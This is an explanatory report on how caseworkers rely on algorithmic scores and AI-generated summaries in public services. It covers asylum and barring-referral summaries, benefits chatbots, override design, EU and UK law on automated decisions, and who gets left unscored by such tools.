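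A 40-page referral about a teaching assistant might mention on page 31 that a previous school raised the same concern. If the AI tool's search picks out only passages about the latest incident, its summary will omit the earlier concern. Every sentence in the summary could still be true and every citation could lead to the right document, so a caseworker could check all the citations without reading page 31.

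The register entry lists over-reliance as a risk and proposes training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality checks. Illingworth objects that this amounts to telling people to rely on the tool less. The objection is a little unfair, because quality checks could find omissions if the checker read the whole file before the summary. But it is reasonable to doubt that instructions will help, since telling students to verify the cockpit aid's prompts made no significant difference.

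The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages, and then on about 140 real cases. It hasn't published an accuracy figure, according to Illingworth. Even if none of the 140 summaries had omitted anything important, the true rate of serious omissions could plausibly be as high as about 2 percent (3 ÷ 140), or around 25 cases a month.

Mistakes that point towards barring someone are also easier to catch than mistakes that lead a caseworker to close a case. If the DBS is minded to bar someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they can challenge a false claim. If a caseworker closes a case at triage because the summary left something out, that step never happens. The DBS seems to value detail in the evidence it receives from others, since its *How to make a good quality barring referral* asks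 employers for first-hand witness statements and specifies "not summary".

### Summaries of asylum interviews

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, evaluated pilots of two AI tools in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One tool summarises interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other finds and summarises policy information about the claimant's country. Both pilots compared staff who had a tool with staff who did not, but the Home Office chose the offices by availability and does not report assigning staff at random.

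| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Effect on decision quality | None found | None found |

The 23-minute saving was 32 percent, so reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That may explain much of the saving, but staff who already know what a claim is about might also read the whole transcript faster. The pilot relied on self-reported times, which can't show how staff read the transcripts.

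Reviewers checked the quality of a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion from each group. The evaluation gives neither the proportions nor the number of decisions, so it could have missed a sizeable effect. The Home Office looked for over-reliance mainly by asking staff about it. None of the 11 people interviewed about the summaries thought a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, because people can misjudge their own reliance, as the pilots in the simulator did.

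The biggest problem is that specialists checked every summary before staff saw it and removed the 9 percent they considered inaccurate or incomplete. Staff handled those cases in the usual way, so the pilot couldn't show what staff do with the summaries most likely to mislead them. Removing them may also have exaggerated the time saving, if those summaries came from unusually long or confused interviews and the Home Office left those cases out of the average.

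Some mistakes may have got through anyway. Byline Times (2025), citing the news outlet Context, reports that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. If this figure comes from the Home Office's first survey, which 26 people answered, it represents about 13 people. Their reports are mildly reassuring because they show that these caseworkers noticed errors. But caseworkers could report only the errors they noticed, and the pilot summaries didn't show where each point appeared in the transcript.

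The Home Office gave the policy search tool to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. Illingworth describes freedom of information replies showing that specialists have since checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The replies don't include results for the other 19. The 45 failures are 22 percent of all 203 summaries, or 24 percent of the 184 with a known result.

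*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, emphasises that this rate is higher than in the pilot. The two rates aren't directly comparable, however, because the newer test is broader in one way but narrower on omissions. In the pilot, a summary could fail because information was missing. Since the rollout, a summary fails if the checkers think it isn't useful for getting to know the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score for that alone can't make it fail.

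Open Rights Group also complains that specialists checked only 0.3 percent of summaries between April and July. The Home Office hasn't disclosed the total, but Illingworth gets a similar percentage by assuming one summary for each of about 17,500 cases a month. A random sample of 203 summaries would be large enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 6 percentage points, even though it is a small share of the total. But the specialists can't catch faults in summaries they don't check, so decision-makers have to catch them.

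Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, and they sent seven reports in four months. If the 22 percent failure rate applied to all of the roughly 70,000 summaries in Illingworth's estimate, more than 15,000 would have failed. Caseworkers may have noticed many of these without reporting them, or they may have missed them. The claimant is most likely to spot a missing fact, but the Home Office doesn't show claimants the summary or tell them that it used AI.

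Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes the Home Office's defence that trained caseworkers make the decisions and can't use the tools in isolation. The department has promised to publish updated evaluations, which will matter partly because the tools reportedly use models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, first released in 2023. The failure rates are for those tools, and a current model might do much better. But fewer faults could also give staff less reason to check the output.

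### Chatbot answers about benefits

Answers are easier to test than summaries because researchers can establish the right answer to a question in advance. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how a chatbot's accuracy affects the accuracy of caseworkers who see its suggestions. The caseworkers work for non-profit organisations and help people understand the rules of programmes such as food stamps. They advise clients rather than decide claims, so a mistake might lead someone not to apply.

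All five researchers also contributed to *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, a report by Chen, Esposito and colleagues for Nava, the company that developed the chatbot. They found that the chatbot could make caseworkers more accurate, particularly newer staff. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports an average improvement of 40 percent, with the largest gains in the most difficult client scenarios.

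The "40 percent" improvement could be relative or in percentage points. If caseworkers had answered half of the questions correctly without help, a relative improvement would bring them to 70 percent, and a 40-point improvement would bring them to 90 percent.

An average can also hide what happens when the chatbot is wrong. Here is an invented example with 100 questions and an average improvement of 40 percent.

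| | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 questions the chatbot gets right | 54 | 81 |
| 10 questions the chatbot gets wrong | 6 | 3 |
| All 100 questions | 60 | 84 |

With the chatbot, these caseworkers do much better overall, but they get half as many answers right on the questions where it is wrong. An agency needs both rows to decide whether to use it. The chatbot is worth using if its ten bad answers are scattered across minor rules. But if they all concern one group, such as migrants with an unusual legal status, that group could get worse advice even as the average improves.

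The larger gains among newer staff resemble the pattern in Allegheny County, where junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior ones. But newer staff may have gained more because they knew less to begin with, even if everyone relied on the chatbot equally.

The evaluation also included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, in which use of the chatbot tended to decline. Caseworkers have to ask a chatbot for help, so they can stop using it without rejecting any of its answers, while a summary automatically added to a file is harder to ignore.

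### Case notes and drafts

For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used a language model to find notes about a family's progress towards the goals in its service plan, and compared the model's labels with their own.

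The model could help to signal progress or gaps in the work, but it failed to detect developments that took a social worker's judgement to recognise, which is where staff would have most wanted help. For example, one plan in the agency's files aimed for a child's parents to handle conflict in a healthy way, and one of the steps was for a family member to learn to control his anger. A note that he attended a course is easy to find, but working out whether the home has become calmer may depend on small details in a dozen notes, none of which mentions the goal.

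Moon and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that they could run locally to protect sensitive data. A newer model might pick up more of those details. They also didn't test how caseworkers would respond to the model's output. Still, they identified a way accurate output could mislead staff. A manager who sees every completed course but few signs of how the family is coping might close a case too early.

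Software that transcribes a visit or drafts a note affects what goes into the file. Rothera's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for England's Department for Education, is part of a project on reducing social workers' unnecessary workload. Measuring time is sensible, but an error in a note can stay on file long after the visit. If a draft turns "he has threatened to hit her" into "he has hit her", later caseworkers may treat the assault as fact, and a risk score could eventually count it as a past incident.

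The social worker who made the visit is well placed to catch errors in an AI-drafted note because they remember what the family said, while someone who reads it a year later has only the text. But memory fades, so checking the draft the same afternoon is safer than checking it on Friday with twenty other drafts.

### What to count instead of overrides

Some measures of reliance on scores also work for text. If a chatbot's answer is either right or wrong, researchers can count how often caseworkers switch their answers to match correct and incorrect advice. Researchers can also show the output for only a random half of cases, as the Dane County trial did with its printout. The DBS could do this at triage and compare how many cases caseworkers send on with and without a summary.

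The agreement rate has no clear meaning for summaries and drafts, because staff have no single recommendation to agree with. The share of a draft that staff leave unchanged is also hard to interpret, since a caseworker might keep 98 percent of a draft because it was good or because they barely read it. Counting changed words doesn't show how important the changes are, since changing "has hit" to "has threatened to hit" matters more than rewriting a whole paragraph for style. Researchers can learn more by counting corrections of fact and additions of missing facts separately, and comparing them with the errors that an independent reader finds in the same drafts.

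A log of which documents staff open would help to test the promise that they still read the evidence, although it can't show whether they read what they open. With a tool like the DBS's, opening the cited documents shows at most that a caseworker is checking what the summary includes. To find an omission, they have to open pages that the summary doesn't cite, so the log should count those separately.

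The most direct test is to give caseworkers practice files with summaries that deliberately leave out a fact. Suppose 80 of 100 caseworkers find an earlier complaint on page 31 of the file when they have no summary. With a summary that mentions the complaint, 95 know about it, but with a summary that leaves it out, only 50 do. The incomplete summary has left 30 fewer caseworkers aware of the complaint than if they had no summary.

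These figures also show how good the summaries would have to be. If p is the share of summaries that include such a fact, the tool helps caseworkers find it on average only when

95p + 50(1 − p) > 80

which means that p must be more than two-thirds. If staff became so reliant on summaries that only 10 found the missing complaint by themselves, p would have to be more than 82 percent. An agency can't work out how accurate its summaries need to be without knowing how often staff still read the file.

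## Can procedures and law change how staff rely on a recommendation?

An agency can decide when staff see a score, what the screen suggests and how much work it takes to disagree, but it can't make them give the score exactly the weight it deserves. The agency's choices can change how often staff follow the software. There is much less evidence that these choices help staff follow it in the right cases.

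### When staff see the score

One proposal is to have staff record a judgement before the score appears. The agency could then tell from its log whether a recommendation changed someone's mind or matched what they already thought. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this online, along with two other ways of making people think first: delaying the advice and showing it only on request. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions under these designs than when the advice came with an explanation, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

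Field evidence for asking staff to judge a case before they see its score is less encouraging. Scores seemed to help more in the county studied in *Better Together?*, where teams saw them before discussing a report, than in Douglas County, where teams saw them after reaching a view. The counties differed in other ways, but people may be reluctant to change a judgement once they have recorded it. An agency that mainly wants to measure reliance could ask for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases.

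Agencies could also show staff a score without a recommendation. In Kentucky, the recommendation influenced judges beyond any effect of the risk label, so without one, staff would probably rely more on their own habits, which is an improvement only if those habits are better than the recommendation. In Allegheny County, the racial gap in investigations shrank most among cases with the high scores that usually came with a default, so removing the default there might widen the gap again.

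### The cost of disagreeing

Some of the best field evidence is for defaults, although their effect in Kentucky faded within a few years. A default pushes staff towards a recommendation whether it is right or wrong, so it matters which mistakes somebody will later notice. If a default leads a county to investigate a family needlessly, the investigator can discover this, but nobody may look again at a report about a child in danger that the default led the county to close. An agency with doubts about its tool could limit defaults to decisions that someone will check later.

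Many agencies also require staff to give a written reason when they depart from a recommendation. Staff depart less often in systems where departing takes more work, but no field study has isolated the effect of having to write a reason. A written reason gives a reviewer something to check. However, if only departures require one, an unsure official can save time by agreeing. Also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements would reduce this incentive.

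What staff are held accountable for may matter more than whether they have to put anything in writing. In a later cockpit experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, students who were made accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. A rule that makes officials accountable only for disagreeing with a recommendation could easily increase it.

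A supervisor's approval is a weak check if the screener and supervisor decide together, since pairs of students in the cockpit did no better than individuals. A supervisor who reads the file before hearing the screener's view, and without seeing the score, would be a more independent check. This would take longer, so an agency might reserve it for a sample of cases or the most serious decisions.

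### Explanations, training and time

Explaining individual recommendations has mostly worked poorly in experiments, including those with police officers. Explaining how the tool works in general may be more useful. A one-page list of the tool's inputs could have corrected Douglas County staff's mistaken belief that parents' criminal records raised the score.

Training can reduce some errors, but in the cockpit it helped students reject wrong instructions without helping them notice what the aid had missed. Telling people that software makes mistakes doesn't show them where to look when it flags nothing.

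Practice on cases with known errors might do more, because staff would find out what they had missed. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The practice cases should include plenty of correct recommendations, since people who see an algorithm err can become too reluctant to use it.

Staff also need time to check recommendations, and Polish counsellors and overworked Spanish police often lacked it. No field trial has varied the time allowed, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Extra time may do little by itself. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the recruiters who spent longest on each application were right only slightly more often than those with no aid.

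### Recommendations designed around the people who use them

Developers usually build a recommendation as if staff would always follow it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, propose designing it around the cases where people are likely to comply. They cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms and the two together, and the combination did best in only 16 of them.

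In their model, a manager decides whether to hire an applicant and knows things that the algorithm doesn't. The manager may comply with a recommendation or ignore it. In principle a manager could also do the opposite of what it suggests, but McLaughlin and Spiess rule this out by assuming that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the recommended choice. When the algorithm always makes a recommendation, the number of mistakes is then

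mistakes = mistakes if managers always complied + mistakes they add by ignoring good advice − mistakes they avoid by ignoring bad advice

Developers normally minimise only the first term. But if managers reliably ignore the advice in some cases, its quality in those cases doesn't matter, and developers can optimise the algorithm for the rest.

In a hypothetical case, five applicants look identical to a hiring algorithm. Two are engineers, and both are good. Only one of the other three is good. Because three of the five are good, an ordinary algorithm recommends hiring them all. A manager who knows that engineers are always good doesn't need advice about them, and the best advice for the other three is not to hire. If the algorithm gives that advice for all five and the manager ignores it for the engineers, four decisions are right, compared with three when the manager follows the ordinary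 algorithm. If the manager follows the new advice every time, only two are right.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this idea online with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions. Participants could see the job an applicant wanted but not the applicant's personality type, while the algorithm had only the personality type. Perfect use of either piece of information alone would make 76 percent of decisions correct. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four algorithms or to no algorithm.

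| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| The best prediction, withheld for some personality types | 78.8% |
| Advice designed for non-engineers only | 81.6% |
| Advice designed for non-engineers, withheld for some personality types | 80.1% |

People given ordinary predictions did no better than the algorithm alone. With any of the other three designs, they did better than both the algorithm and unaided people. The last design should have been the best in theory, with only one mistake in 25 decisions, but it did no better than the simpler advice for non-engineers.

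All participants who had an algorithm saw an explanation of its rule, but 376 of the 961 answered at least one question about it wrongly. The benefits were clearer among the 585 who got every question right. Those participants may simply have been more careful, but a design that depends on staff ignoring certain advice is risky if they don't know which advice to ignore.

A public agency would find this much harder. The experimenters had created the applicants, so they knew exactly what participants could see and when that information was decisive. They also showed participants how job, personality and ability were related. A child-protection agency would have to use past cases to learn when its screeners' judgement is reliable, and check again as staff changed. Advice designed on the assumption that experienced staff would ignore it could also mislead newcomers.

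Accountability is also a problem, because the agency would knowingly give some people a worse recommendation than it could, expecting an official to reject it. This would be hard to defend to someone whose official accepted it. Withholding the recommendation in cases where staff tend to know better is easier to defend, but it produced a smaller improvement in the experiment.

### A limited number of departures

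An agency could instead limit how often staff override recommendations. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides, K, to use over T periods. In each period, two households compete for one place. The default gives it to the household that is worse off, but the other household may benefit more. The caseworker can see how much more benefit an override would bring and must decide whether to use one now or save it.

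The best rule is to override only when

gain from overriding now ≥ expected value of keeping the override for later

Suppose a caseworker has one override left to use over two weeks. Next week there is a 50 percent chance that the default will be the best choice, and a 50 percent chance that an override will gain 10 points of welfare. Keeping the override is therefore worth 5 points on average, so the caseworker should use it this week only for a gain of at least 5, and next week for any gain.

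Doubling every possible gain would also double the value of waiting, so the caseworker would override just as often. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds with any number of periods and overrides, for a broad class of distributions. The shape of the distribution does matter. If most overrides help a little but a few prevent a disaster, it is better to wait for those few. If the gains are all fairly similar, it makes sense to use overrides earlier.

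The researchers compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no algorithmic recommendation, so the researchers trained a small decision tree to predict the usual placement from 34 facts about each household. They used this prediction as the baseline and counted any other placement as an override.

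Caseworkers were less likely to move a household down to shelter against the tree's prediction when more transitional housing had become free in the previous week. The odds fell by 19 percent for a typical increase of 4.4 departures from transitional housing, but rose by 16 percent for a typical increase of 5.7 departures from shelters. The odds of an override of either kind were 24 percent higher on Mondays than on other weekdays.

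These results fit the model, but they would also appear if caseworkers filled whatever beds were free. The tree's prediction doesn't account for free beds, so filling them can look like an override. Some overrides may also reflect ordinary rules the tree didn't learn. Pokharel and colleagues treat the Monday result as descriptive, since households that waited over the weekend may have been in worse shape.

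The study therefore doesn't show that a cap on overrides would improve decisions. Caseworkers in St. Louis had no cap, and with one, two identical households could get different help because one arrived after the overrides had run out. The findings are more useful as a warning that override rates may rise even when staff trust the rule as much as before. A rise in March, for example, may mean that beds became free.

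### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A government can still authorise such decisions through a law that includes suitable safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, these decisions should not concern a child.

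The word "solely" seems to exempt any agency that has an official sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exemption in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call the SCHUFA ruling. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about her. SCHUFA wouldn't disclose how it had weighted her data, and said its customers made the decisions.

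The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. Where national law permits such scoring, people must at least be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision.

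The ruling doesn't define "strongly" as a percentage. The court relied on a finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. This agreement rate can't show how many of those applicants the banks would have refused without the score. Inferring reliance from it is reasonable for consumer loans, because a bank may know little else about the applicant. The same rate would be weaker evidence of reliance for a caseworker who has interviewed a family.

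It is also less clear how far the ruling applies when the same public agency calculates and uses the score. That agency has both the score and the reasons for its decision, so the gap in protection that worried the court is smaller. Still, Poland's old profiling system shows that a formal power to override may make little difference in practice.

A European Commission proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a digital rights campaign group. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states dropped the change from an early compromise draft. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article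 22 still applied in early December 2026.

### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act goes further by naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits.

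These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes benefit systems. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems already in use before the 2027 date, unless they significantly change the design. The regulation also softened a separate duty on staff training, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

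One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline that was later updated. That standard covers developers' quality management, so it is unlikely to help an agency check whether its caseworkers over-rely on a score.

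The experiments give little reason to expect that awareness of automation bias will change much on its own. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the agency decides how many cases each official handles and who has to explain a departure from the recommendation.

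The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Checking separately is more promising than working side by side, as the cockpit pairs did. But the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, who are the most likely to use such systems, where the requirement is considered disproportionate.

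### Britain and Canada

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act allows more automated decisions than before, but sets stricter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision must be able to learn about it, respond, get human intervention and contest it.

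"Meaningful" is a better test than whether a human clicked a button, but the Act sets no minimum for the time an official spends or the information they read. An official who accepts a suggestion with one click may have thought hard about it or not at all. The Act lets ministers specify what does and doesn't count as meaningful, so the test could become stricter or easier to meet.

Canada's federal government covers recommendations more directly. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, applies to software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. A department must complete a questionnaire that assigns its system one of four impact levels, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The department must also state whether staff can override the system and whether it will log overrides. A log helps, but without a baseline nobody can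 tell from it whether staff are exercising judgement.

### Does oversight ask too much of people?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people can't do what rules like these ask of them. Officials often can't tell good recommendations from bad ones, and neither explanations nor the freedom to override reliably helps them do so.

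If this is right, oversight can do more harm than good. Promising that a person will check the recommendations makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the agency and the developer can then blame the caseworker for not catching it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

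Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and to provide evidence that its staff can carry out the proposed oversight. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. Allegheny County's screeners limited the damage from a software fault, staff in the *Better Together?* trial probably did better than the score would have done alone, and some bail judges beat the algorithm. But most of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the screeners had access to correct records, which staff elsewhere may lack. An agency therefore can't assume that its own staff can oversee the system they use.

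Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. A named official can explain a decision, hear evidence that the software never had, and answer to a court. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want this even if the official makes as many mistakes as the software.

Reviewing an appeal is also easier than finding the one wrong recommendation among 50, because the person appealing has already picked out the case and can bring the missing payslip or point out that the record belongs to somebody else. But appeals help only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it, so they don't help a child whose report a county wrongly closed.

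These replies support keeping a human decision-maker and a right of appeal, but they don't justify using a doubtful algorithm on the promise that staff will catch its mistakes. Green's demand for evidence before adoption therefore still applies.

### How would an agency know that its oversight works?

An agency needs to count both the mistakes its staff correct and the ones they introduce. In a hypothetical year, staff receive 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong.

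| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staff follow it | 9,100 | 300 |
| Staff depart from it | 400 | 200 |

The agency could truthfully report that its staff caught 200 errors, or 40 percent of the total. But staff also rejected 400 correct recommendations, so they made 700 wrong decisions, compared with 500 if they had followed every recommendation. This oversight reduces harm only if following a wrong recommendation is, on average, more than twice as bad as rejecting a correct one.

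Real agencies can't fill in this table from their logs, because they rarely know which recommendations were right. They could ask experienced reviewers to judge a random sample of cases, including ones where staff agreed with the software, and hide both the recommendation and the staff decision from them. Reviewers make mistakes too, so two of them should judge each case separately. Agencies should also use later outcomes that they can observe whatever staff decide, such as hospital visits.

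A more direct test is to plant wrong recommendations in realistic practice cases and count how many of them staff catch. If staff catch 40 of 100, the true rate is probably between 30 and 50 percent. The agency should plant scores that are too low as well as too high, and run the test during busy weeks. It should also report results separately for different groups of clients, since staff may question the software more readily for some than for others.

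The agency can test whether the recommendation changes decisions by hiding it in a random share of cases, as Dane County did. It should also record how many people knew they could appeal, how many did, and how often they won. Before the tests begin, it should state publicly which results would lead it to change the procedure or stop using the software. Otherwise, it could describe a low override rate as proof of a good algorithm and a high one as proof of good oversight.

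## Who goes unscored, and why?

An agency can plant errors, hide recommendations and audit overrides, but these tests cover only people whom the software has scored. Someone it never scored won't appear in the override log or in a sample of recommendations pulled for review.

Debates about government data have mostly been about the state knowing too much. *Big Data and Its Exclusions* (Lerman, 2013) argues that being overlooked is a separate harm, which privacy law does little to prevent. The essay compares two invented people. One is a professional in Manhattan whose phone, bank cards, toll tag and social media accounts produce data all day. The other works part-time for cash in a restaurant in Camden, New Jersey, has no phone or computer, and pays cash on the bus. If a city plans its bus routes from card payments, it will leave out the trips of people like her.

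Lerman argued that these omissions are "nonrandom", because poverty, geography and way of life influence who is missing. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but collecting more data of the same kind won't correct these omissions. Lerman proposed a legal guarantee that the state would treat people with few records equally when it allocates services, in effect "a right not to be forgotten". Existing US equality law would not protect them well, partly because it doesn't treat the poor as a protected class.

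The essay was a warning rather than a study. Who is missing depends on where a system gets its data, so the essay's contrast can reverse in welfare and child protection. In those systems, the man in Camden may have a long file from food stamps or a public clinic, while the woman in Manhattan has none.

### A missing input, not a mistaken weight

The economist Catherine Tucker gave the problem a name. Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, used the term for cases in which an algorithm can't make a prediction about someone because it lacks data about them. A later paper, Tucker's *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (2025), defines it more broadly as "failure or harm arising from insufficient input data". Tucker separates exclusion from bias with a standard equation:

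Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the outcome to predict, X is the recorded facts about this person, β is the weights the software learned from other people, and ε is whatever those facts don't explain.

Suppose a housing tool adds 2 points for each shelter stay and 3 for each emergency hospital visit. Those weights are β. A man with four stays and one visit scores (2 × 4) + (3 × 1) = 11. If the weights are wrong for people like him, his score is biased. If the database contains nothing about him, there is no X to multiply, and the tool can't score him even if the weights are right. Tucker compares this to a GPS device in a tunnel, which may have a perfect map but can't give directions without the car's position.

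The two problems often overlap, since people who lack records when staff run a tool were probably also scarce in the data used to set its weights. An agency still has to check for each one differently. Comparing the scores of Black and White clients can reveal a skewed weight, but it leaves out everyone without a score.

Statisticians can sometimes fill in a person's missing value using data from similar people, but only if they know enough about the person to tell who is similar. Tucker's research on companies that trade in consumer data suggests that many real systems return no prediction instead of filling in missing values.

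### Where people drop out

An agency can score someone only if it has come into contact with them, recorded something about them, linked that record to their other records and gathered enough data to calculate a score. Its rules must also let staff use the tool on the case. People can drop out at any of these five steps. If nine in ten of those who reached each step got past it, only 59 percent would get a score.

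Some people never interact with an agency's system because they lack the technology it requires. Boston's Street Bump app used the sensors in residents' phones to detect potholes as they drove. Poorer households had fewer smartphones and smaller data plans, so the city would have had less data about their streets. According to Tucker, Boston eventually let only its own staff collect the data.

From late 2006, Indiana steered welfare applicants from county offices to an online system, although nearly half of low-income families had no internet access, according to *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, a 2018 Scientific American article by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. Over three years the state denied a million applications, 54 percent more than in the previous three. Lack of internet access was one of several problems. The state had also failed to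 digitise old paperwork and made people submit it again. The count of denials leaves out anyone who gave up before applying.

Other people do have contact with the agency, but staff don't record the relevant fact about them. Homeless people, asylum seekers and former prisoners all use health services, but Pearce, Borschmann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Advancing cross-sectoral data linkage to understand and address the health impacts* that health workers don't routinely record those circumstances. A hospital may therefore have a file on a homeless man's broken wrist that a search for homeless patients won't find.

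Records can also disappear. Until March 2011, housing support services in England, including those for women fleeing violence, sent standard data on every client to a central office. Local authorities then took over the funding. Bowstead found in *Unsettled populations* that the services still collect masses of data, but not in a consistent form, and lose some of it when they replace their computer systems.

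Pennsylvania law requires some records to be removed. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that an unfounded report of abuse or neglect is deleted from the case system after a year and 120 days. This protects families from old, unsubstantiated allegations, but it also means that the county's screening tool may not distinguish a family reported two years ago from one that has never been reported.

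Even when the records exist, the agency has to work out which ones belong to the same person. Without a shared identity number, it may have to match names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses. Tucker points out that these details are least stable for people in difficulty. The poorest American households move often, sometimes in and out of shelters. New immigrants may have few records to match, and a woman who has left a violent partner may deliberately use a different name.

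Allegheny County uses software to estimate which records belong to the same person, but acknowledges that the software misses some matches, so a score can leave out data held under a second identity number. If a mother has two past referrals under her maiden name and one under her married name, the tool may count only one. Conversely, when a phone company gives an old number to a new customer, a database may merge the two people and give one of them a history that isn't theirs.

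A person can also have correctly linked records that are too thin to score. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Housing Assessment* describes a tool that uses county records to help decide which homeless people get priority for supportive housing. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics, the Auckland group behind several of the county's models, some callers don't have enough administrative data for the tool to score them. Staff instead use an alternative tool that scores them from homelessness records and their answers to a few questions. The county's DHS developed this kind of alternative after people raised concerns about the accuracy and completeness of its records on homeless people.

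When a tool cannot score some people, the alternative used for them also matters. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) found that the county's previous questionnaire tended to give White clients higher risk scores than Black clients, and that White clients received housing services at a higher rate. The new tool's scores were similar across racial groups, but the researchers found no corresponding fall in the service gap, which they attribute to the alternative tool. If they are right, the gap persisted partly because the county had to score some people differently.

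Finally, a rule can keep people out no matter how much information exists about them. Britain's large national surveys sample households from a Royal Mail list of addresses, which excludes women in refuges and people in prison. These surveys aren't risk scores, but the government uses one of them to estimate how common domestic abuse is. Bowstead points out that this survey leaves out women who have just left home because of abuse.

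Staff can unintentionally create a similar exclusion. In late 2017, Allegheny County's call screeners were short-staffed and had more calls than usual, so they began sorting reports into three piles by apparent seriousness before running the tool. When they ran it on the "likely not serious" pile, sometimes a week or two later, some reports received high scores. The county admits it was lucky to notice, and now monitors how long reports wait for a score.

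### No score, or a score from an empty record?

When the software returns no score, staff can see that something is missing. A normal-looking score calculated from almost no data may be more dangerous. If the housing tool enters a zero for the shelter stays it can't find, the man who should score 11 gets a 3. Somebody who has never slept in a shelter but went to hospital once also gets a 3, and staff can't tell the two apart.

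In *‘For good measure’*, Giest and Samuels (2020) call a gap "hidden" when a government relies on a dataset without realising who or what is missing from it. By their definition, a blank on the screen is a known gap, while the misleading 3 is a hidden one.

Under the rule Allegheny County described in 2019, its screening tool gives no score if the only data on everyone in a report are demographic details such as age and address. Any further data about just one person are enough for a score. In April 2017, about 10 percent of referrals had no score.

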